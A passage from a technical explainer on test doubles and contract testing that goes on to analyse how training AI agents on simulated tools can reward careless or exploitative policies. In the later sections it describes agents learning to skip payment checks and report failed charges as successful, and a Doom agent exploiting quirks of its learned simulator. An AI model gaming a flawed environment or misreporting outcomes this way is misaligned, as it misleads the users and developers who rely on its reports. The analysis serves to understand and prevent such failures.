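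An agent's test also lost fault-detection credit in a task from MyBatis, a database library, because it did not detect a call to a method named `wasNull`, which the reference forbids. The method only reports whether the last value read from the database was empty, so an extra call would probably do no harm. A test that failed because of one might raise the kind of false alarm that made AgitarOne's tests hard to use.

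The agents also lacked information that a programmer would often have. Ning and colleagues deleted the code of the replaced dependencies from the agents' workspace and cut off internet access, to imitate cases where the real dependency isn't available. The agents therefore couldn't read or call a dependency to find out how it behaves. Their low scores for stubbed values are partly a result of this design, and don't predict how well an agent would do with the source code or a running copy of the service.

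These limits make the fidelity scores a poor estimate of how often an agent's doubles differ from the real services they replace, but they don't weaken the finding that a passing test is little evidence that its stubs are accurate. In the smaller experiment, the agents passed every test with stubs that often differed from the reference, so passing couldn't show which of two different stubs was closer to the real service.

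### Running the same tests twice

None of these experiments ran the same test suite both with doubles and with the real services. TrainTicket comes closest, but its students wrote different tests for each level, so the component suite might have missed a fault because a double was wrong or because nobody wrote the right test. Running the same tests with the same inputs both times would rule out the second explanation.

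Each test would then have one of four outcomes: a pass both times, a failure both times, a false pass or a false alarm. In the first two cases, the double would have made no difference. The false passes would also show how often a suite with doubles passes a program that uses the real service wrongly. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule used an invented figure for this rate.

TrainTicket would be a practical place to start, because its test suites are public and all of its services can run on a researcher's own computers. Some tests wouldn't transfer directly, because a real service won't fail on demand as a saboteur stub does, and checking calls requires something to record them on their way to the real service. Researchers would also have to reset the stored data before each test and repeat the tests to separate real disagreements from random network failures.

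The experiment would need many projects rather than one system, because the number of false passes depends on how well each team understood the services it replaced. Some of the projects would need to rely on outside services whose code the programmers have never seen. The experiment would also need faults from the projects' own histories, since a tool that changes only the code under test can't produce a misunderstanding that the code and its double share.

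## Methods for checking a double against the real service

Programmers can check a double they wrote by running the same contract tests on it and on the real service. Other methods take less or more effort, and each misses some kinds of mistake. Those that take the least effort compare only names and arguments.

### Names and arguments

Python's mocking library can copy the method names and arguments of a real class into a double, a feature called autospec:

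```python
card_service = create_autospec(RealCardService, instance=True)
card_service.charge.return_value = True
```

If the payment code misspells `charge` or leaves out the amount, this double raises an error. An ordinary Python mock accepts both mistakes. Calling the misspelled method returns an object that counts as true in an `if` statement, so the shop would ship the order. Autospec also reveals some drift, because it reads the real class on every run. If a new version of the card company's Python library requires a third argument for `charge`, the shop's tests fail once a programmer installs that version.

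Autospec doesn't check what the arguments mean. The call `charge(500, card)` passes because it has the right number of arguments, and so would the swapped seat and price in Searls's example or an amount in dollars. More precise names and types help. If the argument is called `amount_cents` and the shop's code has to pass it by name, a programmer who thinks in dollars will probably notice. The consultant J. B. Rainsberger writes on his blog, The Code Whisperer, that checking syntax is more useful in a language with more precise types. But the card company chooses the names and types in its library, and many libraries accept any whole number.

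The Java library Mockito has a feature called strict stubs, which makes a test fail if the code calls a stubbed method with arguments that the programmer didn't list, or if it never uses one of the stubs. By contrast, Trenk and Bly show a stub that declines every charge, whatever the card or amount. A test with that stub gives the same result whether the payment code sends 500 or 5,000, while a strict stub for 500 makes the test fail if the code sends 5,000.

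Strict stubs compare the code with the test, though, not with the real service, so they miss the mistake about dollars. If a colleague later corrects the code to send 50,000, the strict stub for 500 makes the test fail even though the code is now right.

The rule about unused stubs can reveal faults that a test's other checks miss. Li and Fazzini (2024), in *Automatically Removing Unnecessary Stubbings from Test Suites*, studied 128 Java projects in which 280 stub definitions led to 1,529 unused stubs, counting a shared definition once for each test that doesn't use it. Their tool found a way to remove the unused stubs for 276 of the definitions, and the projects had accepted 83 of the changes. The tool assumes that an unused stub is unnecessary if all the tests pass. That is usually true, but suppose a fault makes `make_payment` return `True` without charging the card. A check on the result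 would pass, and the unused stub for `charge` would be the only sign of the fault. A programmer should therefore find out why a stub is unused before deleting it.

### The same tests for the fake and the real service

Suppose the card service can also return the text of a customer's latest receipt, and the shop's fake imitates this. A programmer who still thinks in dollars might write three contract tests:

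```python
def check_approval(service):
    assert service.charge(VALID_CARD, 500) == True

def check_small_order(service):
    assert service.charge(VALID_CARD, 10) == True

def check_receipt(service):
    service.charge(VALID_CARD, 500)
    assert service.receipt(VALID_CARD) == "$500.00"
```

Each function runs twice, once with a new fake and once with the card company's test service, which moves no money.

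| Test | Fake | Card company's test service |
|---|---|---|
| `check_approval` | Passes | Passes |
| `check_small_order` | Passes | Fails, because the service rejects a ten-cent charge |
| `check_receipt` | Passes | Fails, because the receipt shows $5.00 |

The programmer found the mistake without suspecting it, which would have been impossible with tests that used only the fake. But `check_approval` missed it, because a $5 charge is as valid as a $500 one. A test that read the amount back as a number would also have missed it, since the service would return the same 500 it received. To reveal a wrong unit, a contract test has to hit one of the service's limits or check something that states the unit, such as a receipt.

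The programmer then corrects the contract tests and the fake, so that 50,000 produces a receipt for $500.00 and a charge of 10 raises an error. The shop's other tests use the same fake, so the ones that depend on the currency unit fail until someone corrects the payment code.

Stubs need contract tests as well, and The Code Whisperer has two rules for pairing them. If a stub returns a value, a contract test should show that the real service returns it. If a mock expects a call, a contract test should make that call and show what happens. For the payment program, the first rule leads to `check_approval`, which misses the wrong unit. The second is better because a charge of 500 takes money from the customer's account, and a programmer who checks how much will find the mistake. Programmers have to keep these pairs matched by hand. Rainsberger admits that someone can change a stub without noticing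 that it now contradicts the contract test, so contract tests alone don't prevent drift.

Contract tests are also poor at checking rare errors. Card companies often provide card numbers that cause a decline, but a programmer usually can't make the real service hang in the middle of a payment. And the card company's test service, which is itself a double, can differ from the live service in its speed, its fraud checks or when it gets updates.

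### Google's rules for fakes

Google's rule that a service's owners should write its fake is partly a response to drift. Graves points out in *Larger Testing*, another chapter on testing at Google, that if developers change a service but can't see another team's test, they get no signal that the test's mock needs updating. If the owners maintain the fake, the people who change the service are also responsible for updating the fake.

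The owners also have to test the fake. Trenk and Bly recommend contract tests for this, which run against both the fake and the real service. The runs against the real service are slow, but only the owners need to do them, and every other team benefits through the fake. A fake is therefore easily worth the work for a service with hundreds of users, but it may not be for one with only a handful. The owners can also save work by faking only the part that tests can't use, such as the database, and leaving the classes that call it as they are.

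Google's rule that a fake should raise an error on anything it doesn't support takes two lines in the payment fake, which has no refunds:

```python
def refund(self, card, amount):
    raise NotImplementedError("This fake has no refunds")
```

The rule works only if the error reaches the programmer. If the shop's code catches every error and treats it as a declined card, a test of declined refunds will pass for the wrong reason.

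The rule also covers only missing calls, so it doesn't expose missing outcomes of calls the fake supports. For example, the real service sometimes times out on `charge`, but the fake never does. Because the fake supports `charge`, it raises no error to reveal the difference, and a programmer has to know about the timeout to add it.

An online shop can't make its card company follow these rules. Trenk and Bly suggest first asking the company for a fake, because it may not realise how useful one would be. If it refuses, the shop can write a fake of its own adapter, as described earlier, and run the contract tests that the service's owner would normally run. Graves advises against automated tests that call a real outside service, partly because each call may cost money. A reasonable compromise is to run a dozen contract tests every night against the card company's test service and use the fake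 for everything else.

### Contracts that start with the consumer

When two teams in the same company write the two programs, they can divide the work differently. The program that makes the calls is the consumer, and the service that answers them is the provider. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product-search service that returns several facts about each product, including whether it is in stock. Checking stock requires a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system, and none of the consumers use the answer. The provider still can't remove it, because every consumer checks that the whole reply has the agreed format and would reject one without the stock information. Robinson proposes that each consumer state only what it needs, so that the provider can see which changes are safe.

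Pact, an open-source tool, turns these statements into tests. Suppose the card service belongs to another team at the shop's own company. The exchange has five steps:

1. The shop's programmer writes a test that specifies a request, such as a charge of 500, and the expected reply, such as "approved".
2. The shop's code runs against a stand-in that checks the request and gives that reply. If the test passes, Pact saves both in a file, the contract.
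3. The shop's team publishes the file where the payment team's tests can find it.
4. The payment team's tests put the real service into the right state, for instance by adding a card with enough credit. They send it the saved request and compare the real reply with the expected one. The reply may contain extra information, but nothing that the shop expects may be missing.
5. Before either team releases a new version, Pact can report whether that version has passed with the versions already in use.

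The second step matters because it shows what the shop's code really sends. Pact's *FAQ* compares writing the file by hand to "marking your own exam".

Contract testing is good at catching drift between a double and the real service. If the payment team renames "approved" to "accepted", its own tests fail before release and show which consumer the change would have broken. Contract testing can also help when there is no shared test environment. Microsoft's *PACT Contract Testing* (2025) describes a search engine that drew on many other systems, some of which had no environment for integration tests.

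But Pact doesn't catch the wrong unit. The shop's contract contains a charge of 500 and the reply "approved", and the real service does approve a charge of 500 cents. Pact compares replies and doesn't check what else a request causes, such as how much money moves. If the service only queues each request and replies "received", the reply would be the same for any amount. Pact also treats each request separately, so it doesn't check whether a second charge takes account of the first.

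A contract of this kind covers only the cases that someone wrote an example for. If the shop's programmer never thought of a payment held for a fraud review, the real service can pass every test while the shop mishandles such payments. For a similar reason, Pact's developers refused to let programmers mark part of a reply as optional. Suppose the shop's code looks for an optional `decline_reason`, but the real name is `decline_code`. Every reply would satisfy the contract, whether or not it included a reason, so no test would reveal the mistake. The programmer instead has to write one example with a reason and one without. Each example takes time to maintain, so Pact's developers recommend covering the common cases and writing the consumer to cope with unexpected replies.

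This method wouldn't work well with Stripe. Pact's developers recommend it when the two teams know each other, but not for a public service that has too many consumers to discuss a contract with each one.

### Recorded answers

Another way to avoid invented answers is to record real ones. Pact's *Convince me* describes Pact as this method in reverse. A recording tool saves the provider's answers and tests the consumer against them, while Pact saves what the consumer expects and tests the provider against that.

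At Google, according to Graves, a large integration test first runs with the real services while a tool records all the requests and replies. The tool saves the recording only if the large test passes. Smaller tests then reuse the recorded replies. When a smaller test sends a request, the tool looks for a matching one in the recording. If it finds none, the test fails and the engineer has to make a new recording.

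The rules for matching a new request to a recorded one determine how permissive the double is. A request may contain the current time, which never matches exactly, so the replay tool has to ignore some differences. If it also ignored the amount, it would replay the approval of a $5 charge for an order of any size.

A recording doesn't update when the service changes. Google deals with this by rerunning the large test continuously as engineers submit code. A team that records only once is testing against responses that came from the real service but may be out of date.

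Tiwari, Monperrus and Baudry (2022), in *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks*, took the idea further with a tool called RICK, which builds tests from a program in ordinary use. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. RICK finds methods that call other objects, such as `make_payment`, which calls `charge`.
2. While the shop is running, it saves the `PaymentProcessor`, the card, the amount, the answer from `charge` and the result of `make_payment`.
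3. It later writes tests that restore the saved objects, replace the card service with a mock that gives the recorded answer, and run `make_payment` again.

The tests check up to three things: that the method returns the same result, passes the same values to the mock, and makes the same calls in the same order.

The researchers tried RICK on three Java programs: a route planner, a tool for drawing networks and a tool for PDF files. It produced 294 tests for 128 methods. The programs hadn't changed since the recording, so every test should have passed, but only 154 (52%) did. In another 57, at least one check failed, and the remaining 83 ended in an error. Some of the failures came from the doubles. In one, a mock replaced a list of map points but behaved like an empty list, so a loop over the points never ran. For the methods with at least one passing test, the researchers introduced 449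 artificial faults into code the tests reach, and the tests detected 210 (47%).

So real answers don't guarantee an accurate double, because the tool also has to reproduce everything around them. The results may also be a poor guide to live use, since the researchers generated the "production" use themselves, for example by planning routes from their homes to their office. RICK replaces only classes that belong to the project, so it could imitate the shop's own adapter but not the card company's library.

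Recordings contain few rare errors. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the card service times out once in 10,000 charges. A recording of 1,000 charges would then have only about a 10% chance of including a timeout:

```
1 − (9,999 / 10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095
```

In the experiment, RICK used only the first call to each method, out of more than 7 million calls. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that RICK works well for typical use but not for rare cases. A programmer still has to write the saboteur stubs by hand.

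RICK also treats whatever the live program did as correct. If the shop is already sending 500 for a $500 order, RICK records the 500 and the approval, and its tests will fail when somebody fixes the mistake. A recording is strong evidence of how the service answers a request, but it can't show that the program sent the right one.

### Real databases in disposable containers

Some dependencies no longer need a double, because a test can run the real software in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A computer can often start a container in seconds. A test of the shop's payment records can start the same database software that the live shop uses, create empty tables, run, and delete the database. Each run gets its own database, so two programmers can't disturb each other's data.

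Suppose the live database refuses to store two payments with the same order number, and the shop relies on this to avoid charging a customer twice. An in-memory fake may not have that rule, and its author may not know about it. A real database enforces the rule in the test even if nobody remembers it, provided that the test creates the tables with the same instructions as the live shop. It also behaves like the live database when two customers buy the last item at the same moment, although a test has to create that situation deliberately.

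Graves calls a test environment "hermetic" if nothing outside the test can affect it, and notes that this often conflicts with fidelity. A container on a programmer's computer has the right software but not the live shop's settings, its millions of records or its traffic. The settings matter because configuration changes were the leading cause of Google's major outages, and an untested one caused a global outage in 2013. A container can also drift if the live database moves to a new version and the tests keep starting the old one.

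The larger limitation is that a team can only run software in a container if it has a copy. It can run its own services and most databases this way, but not Stripe's payment system, because Stripe doesn't give customers a copy. Some companies offer a fake of their service that runs in a container, but it needs contract tests like any other fake.

### Why not test everything together?

Rainsberger made the best-known argument against writing only integration tests in The Code Whisperer's *Integrated Tests Are a Scam*. He argues that covering every path through components tested together takes roughly the product of the number of paths in each, while testing them separately takes only the sum.

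Suppose a purchase passes through three components: a basket with 5 possible paths through its code, a price calculator with 4 and a payment component with 6. A test of the whole purchase follows one path through each, so testing every combination takes 120 tests. Testing each component separately, with doubles for its neighbours, takes 15:

```
together:    5 × 4 × 6 = 120
separately:  5 + 4 + 6 = 15
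```

The number of path combinations grows much faster than the number of separate paths. Rainsberger's post considers a program with ten layers and three paths in each, which has 30 separate paths but 59,049 combinations. Tidying the code can add combinations without adding paths. According to a listener's notes on Rainsberger's talk, *Integrated Tests Are a Scam*, three components with 3, 5 and 7 paths have 105 combinations. Moving two of the seven paths into a new component raises the number to 150, although the program still has 15 separate paths.

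Nobody writes that many tests, so a team that relies on integration tests covers an unknown fraction of the combinations. When a customer finds a fault, the team adds a few more tests. Rainsberger also thinks large tests allow bad design, because they work equally well on tangled code, which is harder to test in small pieces.

The 15 separate tests are enough only if the doubles are right. Suppose the basket's test uses a stub that returns `False` for a declined card, while the real payment component raises an error. Both components pass their tests, but the first declined card crashes the shop. A contract test prevents this by requiring the payment component to return `False`. Rainsberger's argument therefore depends on contract tests, so the count must include them. If each path produces one kind of outcome, the basket relies on at most 4 kinds of outcome from the price calculator, which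 relies on at most 6 from the payment component. That adds at most ten contract tests, for a total of 25, still far below 120.

The figure of 120 is too high, because the paths aren't independent. If one of the basket's five paths stops at an empty basket, it never reaches the other components, and the number of combinations drops to 97. In the reader discussion of The Code Whisperer's *Integrated Tests Are A Scam*, Rainsberger says that the argument "loses its teeth" when components are no more than three deep, as they are in this example. In that case he relies more on the other advantages of small tests, such as being able to change one part without disturbing the rest.

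More importantly, the argument shows only that integration tests are an inefficient way to check every path. A few of them can still be enough to expose a shared assumption, because such an assumption often affects many paths at once. The mistake about dollars, for example, affects every successful payment, so a test that makes one purchase and checks the receipt would reveal it.

The case for a few integration tests also gets stronger as a program uses more doubles. Graves illustrates this with two very inaccurate doubles, but it also holds for accurate ones. If each double has a 99% chance of matching the real service in every way the program needs, and errors in different doubles are independent, a program with 50 doubles has about a 39% chance of relying on at least one that is wrong.

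Rainsberger's current position is close to this. He has apologised for the tone of the original post and retitled it "Beware the Integrated Tests Scam". On the podcast Dead Code, he recommended small tests when a programmer is worried about particular lines of code, and a few larger ones when something seems wrong but nobody can say where. In The Code Whisperer's *Clearing Up the Integrated Tests Scam*, he says he uses large tests to check quickly that the system runs at all, or to show customers that it does what they asked for.

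For the online shop, a small set of tests might cover a successful purchase, a declined card and a purchase repeated after a lost connection, each ending with a check of the receipts. These tests would use the real database and the card company's test service. Contract tests would cover the service's other known answers, and stubs would supply the errors that the test service can't produce on request.

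The table compares the methods by the kind of wrong assumption they can reveal, provided that somebody writes a suitable test.

| Method | Format and units | State | Errors and incomplete answers | Timing and order | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks (autospec) | Names and number of arguments | No | No | No | Only changes to the library's methods |
| Strict stubs | No | No | No | No | No |
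| Contract tests | Yes | Yes | Those the service can produce on request | Mostly order | If the team reruns them |
| Consumer-driven contracts | Format, but rarely units | No | Those with an example | No | Yes, when the provider runs them |
| Recording and replay | Format of replies | Only as recorded | Only as recorded | Only order, as recorded | Only with a new recording |
| Real dependency in a container | Yes | Yes | Those it can produce on request | Partly | If the version is current |
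| A few integration tests | Yes, on the paths they follow | Yes, on the paths they follow | Few | Partly | If the team reruns them |

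## Why training an agent against a double differs from testing a program

When programmers test the online shop's payment code against a double, the code stays the same. A permissive double may hide a fault, but the fault was there before the test, and an integration test can still expose it. When developers train an AI agent on simulated tools, the agent changes, because training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a simulated tool behaves differently from the real one, the agent can learn a fault it didn't have before.

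An agent is also harder to repair than a program. A programmer who finds out about cents can correct `make_payment` in one line. A developer can't edit an agent's habits this way, so the usual repair is to correct the double and retrain the agent.

### How an agent learns from tool calls

A tool-using agent acts by writing the name of a tool and its arguments. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop between the agent and a hidden state, which includes what the user really wants, how each tool works inside, and whether each service is running properly. The agent sees only the user's request, the tool descriptions and the replies to its earlier calls. Each call produces a new reply and may change the hidden state.

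The rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen is its policy. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by repeating four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task several times. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A tool simulator, which is code or another language model standing in for the real services, answers the agent's calls.
3. A program called a verifier scores each attempt.
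4. The training program adjusts the model so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those made in low-scoring attempts less likely.

In training, the double affects how the agent is graded as well as how it acts. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of how developers build training tasks, verifiers for tool use commonly compare the final contents of a database with what was expected. That database is usually part of the double. If the double records a charge that the real card service would have lost, the verifier finds the charge and gives full marks.

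### Charging a card with and without a check

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer and report that the payment went through. The card service replies "received" to every request and processes it a moment later, so the agent has to look up the charge afterwards to find out whether the money moved. One possible policy is to charge the card and report success. The other is to also look up the charge and try again if it failed.

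The figures here are invented. An attempt earns 1 if the customer has really paid and 0 otherwise. The developer subtracts 0.02 for reading the charge back and 0.04 for a retry, because extra calls take time, and a retry always works. If a share *p* of first charges fail, the average scores are:

```
without the check:  1 − p
with the check:     1 − 0.02 − 0.04p
```

| Share of charges that fail | Without the check | With the check |
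|---|---|---|
| 0% (the double) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.9796 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.978 |
| 10% (the real service) | 0.90 | 0.976 |

In a double that never fails, the check is a pure waste of 0.02, and an agent that learns to skip it has learned the right lesson about the double. With the real service, the same agent tells one customer in ten that a failed payment succeeded. The two policies score the same when

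```
1 − p = 0.98 − 0.04p
    p = 0.02 / 0.96 ≈ 0.021
```

Checking is therefore worthwhile if more than about one charge in 48 fails. The double doesn't need the exact failure rate to rank the two policies correctly. If the real service fails 10% of the time, a double that fails 5% of the time still ranks them correctly, but one that fails 1% of the time doesn't.

This requirement is stricter than the one for testing. The subtyping condition requires only that the double can produce every real outcome, and a double that fails once in a thousand charges satisfies it. A programmer can write one test for that rare failure, and the test counts as much as any other. In training, the average score depends on how often each outcome occurs, so if the failure is too rare, the careless policy still scores higher.

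The two errors also lead to unequal losses. If the double fails too often, the agent learns to check a service that doesn't need checking and loses at most 0.02 per payment. If the double fails too rarely, the agent loses 0.076 per payment at a real failure rate of 10%, and more at higher rates.

### How small differences become strong signals

The fourth step needs a way to turn scores into adjustments. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced. It compares attempts at the same task with each other. If the attempts in a group have scores r₁, r₂ and so on, attempt *i* has the advantage

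```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)
```

A positive advantage makes the choices in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts in the double that never fails, and checks the charge in four of them:

```
mean = 0.99      standard deviation = 0.01

without the check:  (1.00 − 0.99) / 0.01 = +1
with the check:     (0.98 − 0.99) / 0.01 = −1
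```

Even a penalty of 0.02 matters, because dividing by the standard deviation removes its size. If the careful attempts had scored 0 instead of 0.98, their advantage would also have been −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general effect: when the answers to a question are nearly all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is low and the advantages are larger.

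Because of this, training can still discourage checking after a developer makes the double more realistic. Suppose that charges now fail on one task in ten, for every attempt at that task. On such a task the careless attempts score 0 and the careful ones 0.94, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.47 and the advantages are again −1 and +1. In every ten tasks, nine push the agent away from checking and one pushes it towards checking, all with equal strength, even though checking has the higher average score. In this example the push changes direction only when more than half the tasks include a failure.

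Without the division, the nine ordinary tasks would each push against checking with a strength of 0.01 and the tenth would push for it with 0.47, so the agent would learn to check. (With the division, evenly split groups of eight still push against checking on average even if failures hit single attempts at random instead of whole tasks.) So an accurate failure rate isn't always enough. The training method also matters, as does the penalty for checking, and a developer who penalizes extra calls can undo the benefit of a better double.

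### When every attempt scores the same

Many developers don't penalize extra calls. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes the usual score as a single verdict at the end of the attempt, with no rewards or penalties before then. If checking carries no penalty and the double never fails, careful and careless attempts all score 1. Each score then equals the mean, so the numerator of the advantage formula is zero. The denominator is also zero, and by convention every attempt gets an advantage of zero.

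The task therefore neither encourages nor discourages checking. *ExTra* (2026) shows that if the developer also uses a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting version, only that penalty still acts on the model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same thing happens in safety training when every response in the group gets the same score, even if all of them are unsafe.

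A developer may not notice that the updates are doing nothing. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the usual charts of loss and accuracy look stable while this happens. For the payment task, the accuracy chart would show a perfect score.

Even without a signal about checking, training can change how often the agent checks. Basic GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Suppose one of the eight attempts includes a check but fails because the agent charged the wrong customer. Training then makes the check slightly less likely, along with the real mistake. In other groups, a check will happen to be in a successful attempt and become slightly more likely. These effects should roughly cancel out over many tasks, but training does not systematically encourage checking.

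Filtering can make the problem harder to find. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks on which every attempt gets the same score "zero-variance prompts", and developers have good reason not to use computing time on them. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, one common filter drops tasks that a strong model solves in 16 out of 16 attempts, because the model has already mastered them. But a model can also solve a payment task 16 times out of 16 because the task's double can't fail. If the double sometimes failed, careful attempts would score higher than careless ones, and the task would be useful for training.

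### How far a score in the double can be wrong

The payment example has one inaccurate reply. For longer tasks, the simulation lemma bounds how misleading a double can be. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002 for programs that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. It requires every transition probability to be nearly right, and the required accuracy depends on the number of possible states. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a form that suits agents better.

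It measures the difference between the double and the real service by total variation. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any set of outcomes. If the real service loses 10% of charges and the double loses none, the total variation for that step is 0.10. Suppose that the total score is always between 0 and 1, a task takes H steps, and the total variation is at most ε at every step. Then for any fixed policy:

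```
| average score in the double − average real score |  ≤  Hε
```

We can see why by imagining the policy running with the double and with the real service side by side, with their random outcomes matched as often as possible. At each step the two runs diverge with probability at most ε, so the chance that they diverge within H steps is at most Hε. They get the same score if they never diverge, as long as the verifier applies the same rules to both, and their scores differ by at most 1 if they do.

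Training adds a second source of error, because it chooses a policy by its score in the double. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how to bound the resulting loss. Call the policy that is best in reality "best", and the one that is best in the double "trained". The loss splits into three parts:

```
real(best) − real(trained)
    =  [real(best) − double(best)]            at most Hε
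    +  [double(best) − double(trained)]       at most 0
    +  [double(trained) − real(trained)]      at most Hε
```

The middle part can't be positive, because no policy scores higher in the double than the trained one. The loss is therefore at most 2Hε. In the payment example, the best policy checks and the trained one doesn't:

```
[0.976 − 0.98] + [0.98 − 1.00] + [1.00 − 0.90]
    = −0.004 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.076
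```

Only the outcome of the first charge differs, so the error in a fixed policy's score is at most 0.10, and the loss is at most 0.20. The careful policy's score is wrong by only 0.004, because that policy repairs the failures that the double leaves out. The careless policy's score is too high by the full 0.10, and this causes the loss.

The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. With 50 calls and a total variation of 0.01 per call, a policy's score could be wrong by 0.5 and the loss could be as large as 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Lobel and Parr show that the usual calculation overstates the error because it counts runs that have already diverged as if they could diverge again. The same reasoning here reduces the score error from 0.5 to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39, which is still large for a double that is wrong on about one call in a hundred. To guarantee a loss below 0.05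 with the simple bound, a developer would need ε below 0.0005, or fewer than one wrong reply in 2,000.

These are worst cases, because they assume that each divergence can ruin the whole task and that training finds the best policy in the double. But many wrong replies do little harm, and a short training run may stop before the agent finds the double's weaknesses.

### Why accuracy on the foreseen cases isn't enough

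In Foster and Rakhlin's exact version of the lemma, the relevant error is an average over the situations that the policy itself reaches. Training changes the policy and therefore this average, so a developer may not be able to keep ε small by comparing the double with the real service on a large sample of calls.

Suppose the real card service rejects any charge without an order number, but the double accepts it. Each look-up of the number lowers the agent's reward by 0.02. Before training, the agent skips the look-up in 10 of 1,000 attempts. The developer sends the same 1,000 charges to the double and to the card company's test service. The two agree on 990 of them, so the double appears to be 99% accurate.

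In the double, an attempt scores 1.00 without the look-up and 0.98 with it, so training makes skipping the look-up more common. Suppose the trained agent skips the look-up in 990 of 1,000 attempts and gives up when the service rejects a charge.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Charges on which the double is right | 99% | 1% |
| Average score in the double | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average real score | 0.97 | 0.01 |

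The double is the same in both columns, but its accuracy fell because the agent now mostly makes the one kind of call that the double gets wrong. During training, the developer sees only the agent's score in the double, which improved.

Reinforcement learning researchers knew of this problem long before they trained agents to call tools. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how training against a learned model can lead a policy into unfamiliar states, where the model wrongly predicts high scores. *Mismatched No More* (2021) adds that a poor model may still work for training if the agent never enters the situations where the model is wrong. A model's average accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how well an agent will learn from it.

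In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) propose judging a simulator by its worst case instead. They search for the policy whose simulated score is furthest from its real score, correct the simulator there, and repeat. To find that policy, they train a second agent that earns points wherever the simulator's predictions are wrong. In a simple two-dimensional control problem, this cut the prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The result may not carry over to calls to a card service, which are a very different setting, and the method needs real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones.

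By the same standard, a double can safely leave out some details. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene badly, but it still ranks policies perfectly if the static doesn't affect what the agent does. Similarly, a double of the card service needn't copy the exact wording of a receipt unless the agent's decisions depend on it.

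Kearns and Singh's algorithm is more cautious and treats every situation it hasn't observed often enough as a dead end worth nothing. Apart from small estimation errors, a policy's score in this model can't be higher than its real score, so the agent gains nothing from entering the unknown parts. A fake that raises an error on any call it doesn't support works similarly, if the verifier gives no credit for the attempt. But the agent never learns useful actions that the model leaves out. Kearns and Singh solve this by sending the agent to explore those situations in the real environment, but a shop could hardly let an agent explore with its customers' cards.

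### What the agent brings with it

The agents in the payment examples are simplified to have no habits except those they learn from the double. Real agents start as language models trained on a great deal of text about failed payments, timeouts and careful programming. Developers often train them to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts before reinforcement learning. If those attempts include checks, the agent starts reinforcement learning with a habit of checking.

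Group-relative training has difficulty weakening a firm habit because it compares only behaviour that occurs. If the agent checks in 99.9% of its attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight include an attempt without the check. In the other groups, every attempt incurs the same 0.02 penalty, so the check has no effect on the advantages. If the agent checks only 90% of the time, about 57% of groups include at least one attempt without the check, and the habit may disappear quickly. The same limit applies to accurate doubles, because an agent that never checks can't learn from its scores that checking would have helped.

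Most agents also train in many environments, some of which run real software with real failures. A habit rewarded in one environment may carry over to others. Zhou and colleagues found, for example, that an agent trained without any runtime errors became more persistent in retrying after them. Carelessness could presumably spread in the same way, so a single lenient double among a hundred environments might do little harm, or it might affect the agent's work in the other environments too.

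Finally, an agent can recover from an error it never met in training. `make_payment` has no instructions for a timeout, so it fails the same way every time, but an agent can read the error message and decide to try again. In the order-number example, a capable agent would probably read the rejection, look up the number and repeat the charge, making its real score far better than 0.01.

That ability depends on seeing the error. When a charge fails after the service has replied "received", the agent that skips the check has only the same reply it would get for a successful payment, so it can't react to the failure.

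## Experiments with agents trained on simulated tools

The losses calculated for the payment agent depend on invented failure rates, but experiments have shown that agents trained in error-free environments lose accuracy when errors occur. Agents trained on simulated tools have also improved on tests outside their training, however, and it is hard to tell how much of either result comes from how accurately the double imitates the real tool.

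### A game in which the monsters stopped shooting

The classic demonstration is older than tool-using language models. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scene from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved if the agent's average score over 100 games is above 750.

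The agent did all its training in a learned copy of the game:

1. A program that moved at random played 10,000 games.
2. One neural network learned from the recordings to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next picture's numbers and whether the player would die.
3. The agent trained inside those predictions.
4. The researchers put the trained agent into the real game.

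In early runs, an agent trained inside a neural network's copy of Doom found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. It could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as a case where "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network", which would also fit an agent whose tools are simulated by a language model. The Doom agent had an advantage, though, because it could see the copy's internal state, while a tool-using agent normally sees only the tools' replies.

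Ha and Schmidhuber made the copy harder to exploit by adding randomness. The predicting network gives probabilities for several possible next pictures, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the copy picks an unlikely one.

| Temperature | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
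| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves, no training | – | 210 |

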